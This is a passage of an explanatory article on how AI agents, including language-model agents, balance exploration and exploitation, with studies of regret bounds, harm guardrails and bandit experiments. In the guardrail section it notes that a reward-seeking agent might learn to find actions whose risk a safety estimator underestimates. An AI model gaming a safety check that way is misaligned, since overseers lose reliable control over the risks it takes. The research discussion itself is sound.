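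*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops this idea for agents that learn over many rounds, as part of an approach Kosoy calls infra-Bayesianism. Each of the agent's models gives a set of possible distributions for every action, and the actual distribution may vary within that set from round to round, even in response to the agent's past actions. For instance, a household robot might predict the motion of a cup fairly exactly but give only a range of possibilities for what people will do, so its designer doesn't have to supply a full theory of human behavior.

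Suppose that under one of an agent's models, option X succeeds 50% to 70% of the time and option Y 30% to 90%. X has the better worst case, so if the model is true, always choosing X guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 per round. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of that guaranteed value. If the agent has another true model, under which Y succeeds at least 80% of the time, it must average nearly 0.8 to have low regret. The agent doesn't know in advance which of its models are true.

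To learn this, the algorithm runs a kind of prediction market. Each model has a bettor that bets against the market's current forecast whenever the model and the forecast disagree. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits if the forecast predicts more reward than the agent gets. The algorithm always sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, which means no bettor can keep making money. As a result, the forecast has to become consistent with every true model and can't keep overestimating the agent's reward. The pessimistic bettor is necessary because a forecast can agree with a true model and still be too high. For example, if a model specifies only that an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with it even if the arm always gives 0.8.

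The guarantee requires at least one model's sets to contain whatever the environment does. This condition is much easier to meet than one that requires an exactly correct model, but wider sets guarantee less. If the only true model is the one that guarantees 0.5, an agent that always uses X meets its target even if Y succeeds 90% of the time.

The guarantees can also require a lot of data. For repeated tasks with H steps, S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound over T tasks that grows like H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10 steps, 10 states, 5 actions and all constants set to 1, the bound after a million tasks is 0.7 per task, when the guaranteed value can't exceed 1. It falls to 0.07 after a hundred million tasks. They also acknowledge that their algorithm is computationally inefficient. Each task starts afresh, so the theorem doesn't cover damage that lasts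 from one task to the next.

### A cautious bound on harm

An agent can also keep an ordinary prior but use it more cautiously when someone might get hurt. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it. The guardrail finds the highest probability of harm that any plausible hypothesis about the world assigns to the action, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a set limit.

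Suppose an action has a 0.1% risk of harm under one hypothesis, which has a posterior probability of 97%, and a 50% risk under another, which has a posterior probability of 3%. The average risk is 1.6%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action under a 5% limit. The cautious guardrail rejects the action if the second hypothesis counts as plausible.

The guardrail ranks hypotheses from most to least probable and treats each one as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those above it. The martingale fact from Liu and Li's proof implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior probability. In that case, if α is smaller than this bound, the true hypothesis always stays on the list and the guardrail never underestimates the risk. The result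 doesn't require independent data. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which also plans for the worst plausible world, relies on the same kind of argument.

The guarantee can require extreme caution. If the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and the designer wants 99% confidence, α has to be below 1 in 100,000. A hypothesis with a probability of about 0.001% can then block an action that is safe under every other hypothesis. The agent may also never rule out some hypotheses. In the example with the unknown option, if a loss of 11 counts as harm, the guardrail blocks the trial because the bad world has a 90% probability. Only a trial could rule that world out, so the guardrail keeps blocking the option, however good it might be.

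Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit problem in which high rewards were dangerous. There were ten arms and 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about their payoffs. A run lasted up to 25 rounds, but ended early if a reward went above a threshold and the bandit "exploded". With α close to 0, where the guarantee was useful, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. It also usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Values in between gave results similar to those from averaging the risk over hypotheses, sometimes slightly better or slightly worse.

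Even a guardrail given the true hypothesis allowed frequent explosions when the limit was a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that limit carry a 93% risk of at least one explosion.

The guarantee still requires the prior to give some weight to a hypothesis that is entirely true, including what it implies about harm. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and would like bounds that need only partial explanations of the world. They also have no limit on how often the guardrail rejects harmless actions, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior might help. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and an agent seeking high rewards might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

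## Do AI agents in use explore too much or too little?

Researchers can show from the published formulas for UCB and Thompson sampling that both explore more than a short run justifies. Many AI agents now in use are language models, which have no formula for how much to explore. They read a written record of what they have tried and what happened, then write their next choice. In bandit experiments, these agents have mostly explored too little, repeating an option that did well early and rarely checking the alternatives.

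Krishnamurthy and colleagues found in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024) that language models did not explore reliably, although GPT-4 did better with some prompts. One of their tests had five arms, one that succeeded 60% of the time and four that succeeded 40% of the time. Later studies have tested newer models and looked for the cause of unreliable exploration.

### Repeating an early winner

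In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between two arms for 100 rounds, with 200 runs per condition. In one condition, both arms succeeded 25% of the time. With the least random output settings, the models chose one arm at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini stayed with the same arm after 97% of failures. This did not lower their expected reward, because the arms were equally good.

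When one arm succeeded 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models usually got about 73 or 74 successes, close to the expected maximum of 75. But they almost always began with the arm the prompt mentioned first, which was the better one, so the test reveals little about how they would recover from a bad start. The experimenters also allowed only one-token replies, which left no room for reasoning.

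*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a bad start did matter. An agent had 50 arithmetic questions and could pass each to either of two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. In 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. UCB usually favoured the better peer. Some mistakes are unavoidable, since an agent that tried each peer 25 times would still rank them wrongly about a quarter of the time. The stakes were also small, because always using the worse peer gives only five fewer correct answers on average. But an agent that commits after a few rounds stops collecting evidence about the other peer that could correct a wrong choice.

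### Testing new candidates or old ones

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) studied a larger problem modelled on protein design. Each candidate is a string of four letters, and only 7% of the 160,000 possible strings work. The agent can take 60 noisy measurements and must then nominate one candidate. Only the true value of that candidate counts, so a disappointing test uses up a measurement but loses nothing else. Exploration therefore loses less than it does in an ordinary bandit problem.

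The table gives results for an artificial set of candidates and for GB1, a real protein whose data the experimenters disguised so that models couldn't answer from memory. The best possible value is 8.76 in both. The simple rule re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and otherwise tries untested candidates that differ from it by one letter.

| | Re-tests, artificial set | Value of final pick | Re-tests, GB1 | Value of final pick |
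|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The first three models explored too little. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on the artificial set. It tried many candidates but often nominated one it had measured only once, so a lucky reading could mislead it. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the simple rule on GB1, though the difference is within the uncertainty. The comparison favours the simple rule because Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests after seeing which worked best for each set.

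Karim and Keon also investigated why three of the models re-tested so much. Giving the models either a running summary of the readings or a description of how the candidates' values were related changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three. The models apparently re-tested because they had trouble generating new candidates to try, rather than because they misjudged the value of information.

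*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, on seven sets of laboratory data. The models' written reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, but the models mostly chose experiments similar to those already in the prompt. A stronger stated intention to explore did not make their choices more novel. When the experimenters removed the history from the prompt, the models explored again. The models also changed their beliefs too much in response to new results, so attachment to prior beliefs does not explain the narrow search.

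### What prompts, reasoning and training change

Telling a model to explore can help. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that, in tests with three and five arms, models that weren't explicitly told to explore often committed early to worse arms. But an instruction isn't always enough. When Choi and colleagues asked models to balance exploration against immediate success, the models often did worse than choosing peers at random.

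Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, is a poor substitute for deliberate exploration. At the highest temperature Wang and colleagues tested, Gemini-2.5 chose the better arm only 65% of the time and averaged 50 successes in a task where it had previously got 74. About 2% of its replies were invalid, which can explain only a small part of the drop.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, separated random exploration from directed exploration, which favours options the agent knows little about. They fitted each agent's choices with a score for every arm:

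score = (estimated payoff) + φ × (uncertainty) + ρ × (1 if the agent chose this arm last time, otherwise 0).

The agent is more likely to choose arms with higher scores. A positive φ works like UCB's bonus, while a negative φ makes the agent avoid uncertain arms.

An agent can make too many random choices and still do too little useful exploration. In a task with two arms and ten rounds, run 300 times per setting, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models without reasoning chose more randomly than people did and showed less directed exploration. Reasoning generally raised φ, the measure of directed exploration, and with more reasoning o3-mini exceeded the human level. A second task, run 15 times per setting, had four arms whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, so an agent had to keep returning to neglected arms in case they had improved. Reasoning raised φ for Gemini-2.0-flash and DeepSeek-V3 in this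 task, but it stayed negative for both.

A model may also fail to act on a correct calculation. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma2 27B to calculate UCB scores and follow them in 64 bandit problems of 50 rounds each. The model identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. But after a correct calculation, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried.

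With ten arms, the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma2 tried about 65% of the arms if they wrote out their reasoning and 25% if they didn't. Making the 27B model try every arm once at the start brought it close to UCB. Fine-tuning the smallest model, 2B, with rewards for good choices raised the share of arms it tried by 12 percentage points, and an extra reward for trying new arms during training raised the share further.

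With 20 arms, however, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB after 50 rounds. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short run. UCB also explored too much here, since it had to spend 20 of the 50 rounds trying each arm once. Whether a greedy language model explores too little therefore depends on how long it will run.

Fine-tuning can lower average regret while making rare bad runs more likely. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandit problems lasting 50 rounds. The trained models' average regret was comparable to that of UCB and Thompson sampling, even in runs six times as long, but they were more likely than the untrained models to stop exploring early and fail badly. Some models trained to copy UCB's choices beat UCB on average by dropping an arm after a few poor results.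 Fan and Glynn proved the same trade-off for bandit algorithms, where the lowest average regret comes with a heavy tail. A developer who compares only average regret may therefore choose the model with the worst rare failures.

Most of these studies used models older than those in wide use at the end of 2026. Karim and Keon tested some of the newest models, but gave them no tools and no memory beyond the record in the prompt. Their results may not apply to agents that have both.

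### Posterior sampling carried out by language models

Instead of hoping that a model will explore sensibly, a designer can have it carry out a known algorithm. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, divide posterior sampling among three language models, which repeat these steps:

1. One model reads a written description of what the agent knows and doesn't know, and proposes a plausible hypothesis about the world.
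2. Another chooses actions that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. A third reads the results and rewrites the description.

Arumugam and Griffiths tested this on Krishnamurthy's five-armed problem, using GPT-4o for 100 rounds in 20 runs. The excess exploration of Thompson sampling mostly did not reappear. With the temperature of the first model at 1 or below, its hypotheses in many runs favoured the arm with the most successes so far, so the agent behaved greedily. Above 1, the agent behaved more like ordinary Thompson sampling, and at 1.2 it had lower regret than Thompson sampling over the 100 rounds. Arumugam and Griffiths caution against drawing broad conclusions from 20 runs, and they expect the greedy versions to do badly in longer runs.

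The method also depends on the prior. In a customer service task, the agent had 20 rounds to ask questions or suggest solutions. GPT-4o wrote the prior as a list of possible causes with probabilities, but the list sometimes left out the true solution. When the experimenters added the solution to the list without marking it as correct, the agent did far better than three other designs for language-model agents.

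Planning was harder when the outcomes of actions were uncertain. In RiverSwim, an agent can swim downstream for a tiny reward or upstream for a large one, but each upstream stroke succeeds only 35% of the time. With three positions, the agent's regret grew almost in proportion to time when it used GPT-4o, but was similar to that of ordinary posterior sampling when it used o1-mini. With four positions, regret again grew in proportion to time. GPT-4o sometimes misread probabilities, and in rare cases it left a fact out of the rewritten description, which could stop learning altogether. Exact Bayesian updating never rules out a possibility that still fits the data, so theorems about exact posteriors don't cover this kind of error.

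### Why a mostly greedy recommender avoids noisy options

Recommendation systems can also explore too little, and this can affect some options more than others. Haupt and Narayanan's *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (American Economic Association meeting, 2026) studies a rule called ε-greedy. With probability ε, the agent recommends an option at random. Otherwise, it recommends the option with the highest average payoff so far.

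The agent corrects for bad luck more slowly than for good luck. Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0 and option B gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, so they are equally good on average. If B's total so far is positive, the agent recommends B in nearly every round, so the total keeps changing and any lead from early good luck soon disappears. If the total is negative, the agent recommends B in only a fraction ε/2 of rounds, so the total hardly changes and B can remain behind for a very long time.

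If ε stays at 10%, B is ahead only about 19% of the time in the long run, and the agent recommends it in about 22% of rounds. If ε is 1%, B's share falls to about 7%. A tighter limit on exploration therefore strengthens the bias. Haupt and Narayanan prove that if ε falls to zero slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring forever, the probability of recommending the noisy option approaches zero. Their theorem covers noisy options with symmetric, continuous payoffs, but the bias also appeared in simulations with asymmetric payoffs.

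Users lose nothing on average when the options are equally good, but the seller of option B loses most of its recommendations. Users do lose if the noisier option is better. In one simulation, the agent still chose a worse but predictable option more than half the time after 1,000 rounds.

Optimism removes the bias. Haupt and Narayanan add UCB's bonus to each option's average, with a constant ρ setting its size, so the agent always returns to B eventually. They prove that if ρ is large enough, the agent ends up recommending equally good options equally often. In their simulations, ρ = 2 was large enough but ρ = 0.02 was not.

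They also tried dividing each payoff by the square root of the agent's probability of choosing that option, which gives more weight to results from options the agent rarely chose. This removed the bias when there were two options but did not when they added a third, worse one.

Haupt and Narayanan suggest that the bias could favour established products, a platform's own brand, or loan applicants with less variable credit histories. They base this on a model, without data from a working system. Neither their paper nor the language-model studies report how much exploration an operator allowed in a live recommender, pricing system or clinical trial, or what was lost by limiting it, so we can't tell from them whether such systems explore too much or too little.

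### Which downside bounds can apply

A bandit algorithm that updates its counts or posterior throughout a deployment follows a known rule. The bounds on expected regret, on the tail of the regret distribution and on losses relative to a baseline can apply to it if their assumptions hold.

A language model with fixed weights adapts only to what is in its prompt, so it starts afresh in each conversation unless a developer saves the record and supplies it again. Without that record, a thousand conversations of 50 rounds are a thousand short runs, and the model doesn't benefit from the slow growth of regret over one long run. If it settled on the worse peer in a third of conversations in Choi and colleagues' task, it would lose about 1.7 answers per conversation on average, and that average would not fall with more conversations. No general theorem limits its regret within a conversation either,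 because its method of choosing isn't a known algorithm.

A designer can still get a guarantee by leaving exploration to a known algorithm outside the model. Choi and colleagues use an optimistic bandit algorithm to decide which peer each language model consults. They prove that its regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T × log T if each peer's expected payoff is a fixed weighted sum of features available to the algorithm. Real peers change their answers as they learn, so this assumption may hold only approximately. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which the model picks the option that currently looks best and a standard algorithm such as ε-greedy decides when to explore.

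A separate program could enforce a loss budget in a similar way, by checking each action the language model proposes against the budget and falling back on the baseline policy when necessary. The limit on losses would hold however the model chose its proposals, but the usual regret bound would not, because it depends on those proposals being optimistic. The program would need valid confidence intervals and a known worst case. That is realistic for choosing among ten headlines, but much less so for an agent that writes and runs its own code, because almost every action is new.

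A separate program could also decide when the agent abstains or asks for help. The bounds for those methods would then hold only if that program could recognize unfamiliar situations, so a language model's own stated uncertainty would not be enough.

### Small tests and lasting effects

In most of these experiments, a bad trial loses one round's reward or one measurement, and the same options remain available afterward. None of the bandit tasks includes an option that can do far more harm than the others, so a model that explores little here may not be cautious where harm is possible. The models that kept re-testing old candidates tried more new ones as soon as they had a list. Greedy choice also gives no special protection against disaster, because a greedy agent may keep repeating an action that has worked twice even though each repetition has a 1% chance of destroying something valuable.

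An agent can also take a risky action for the first time without treating it as exploration. Suppose a language model deletes some files because it wrongly assumes they are temporary. A bandit test that measures how often it tries unfamiliar arms would not reveal this mistake.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) comes closer to the problem by testing models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, in text-based worlds where actions change the situation. The tasks involve moving objects around a house, doing science experiments and crafting items from hidden recipes. The models explored poorly, and training that encouraged exploration improved the models that received it. But experimenters can restart a simulated house after any mistake, so an agent that learns to explore thoroughly there has not learned which actions it must avoid in a real house.
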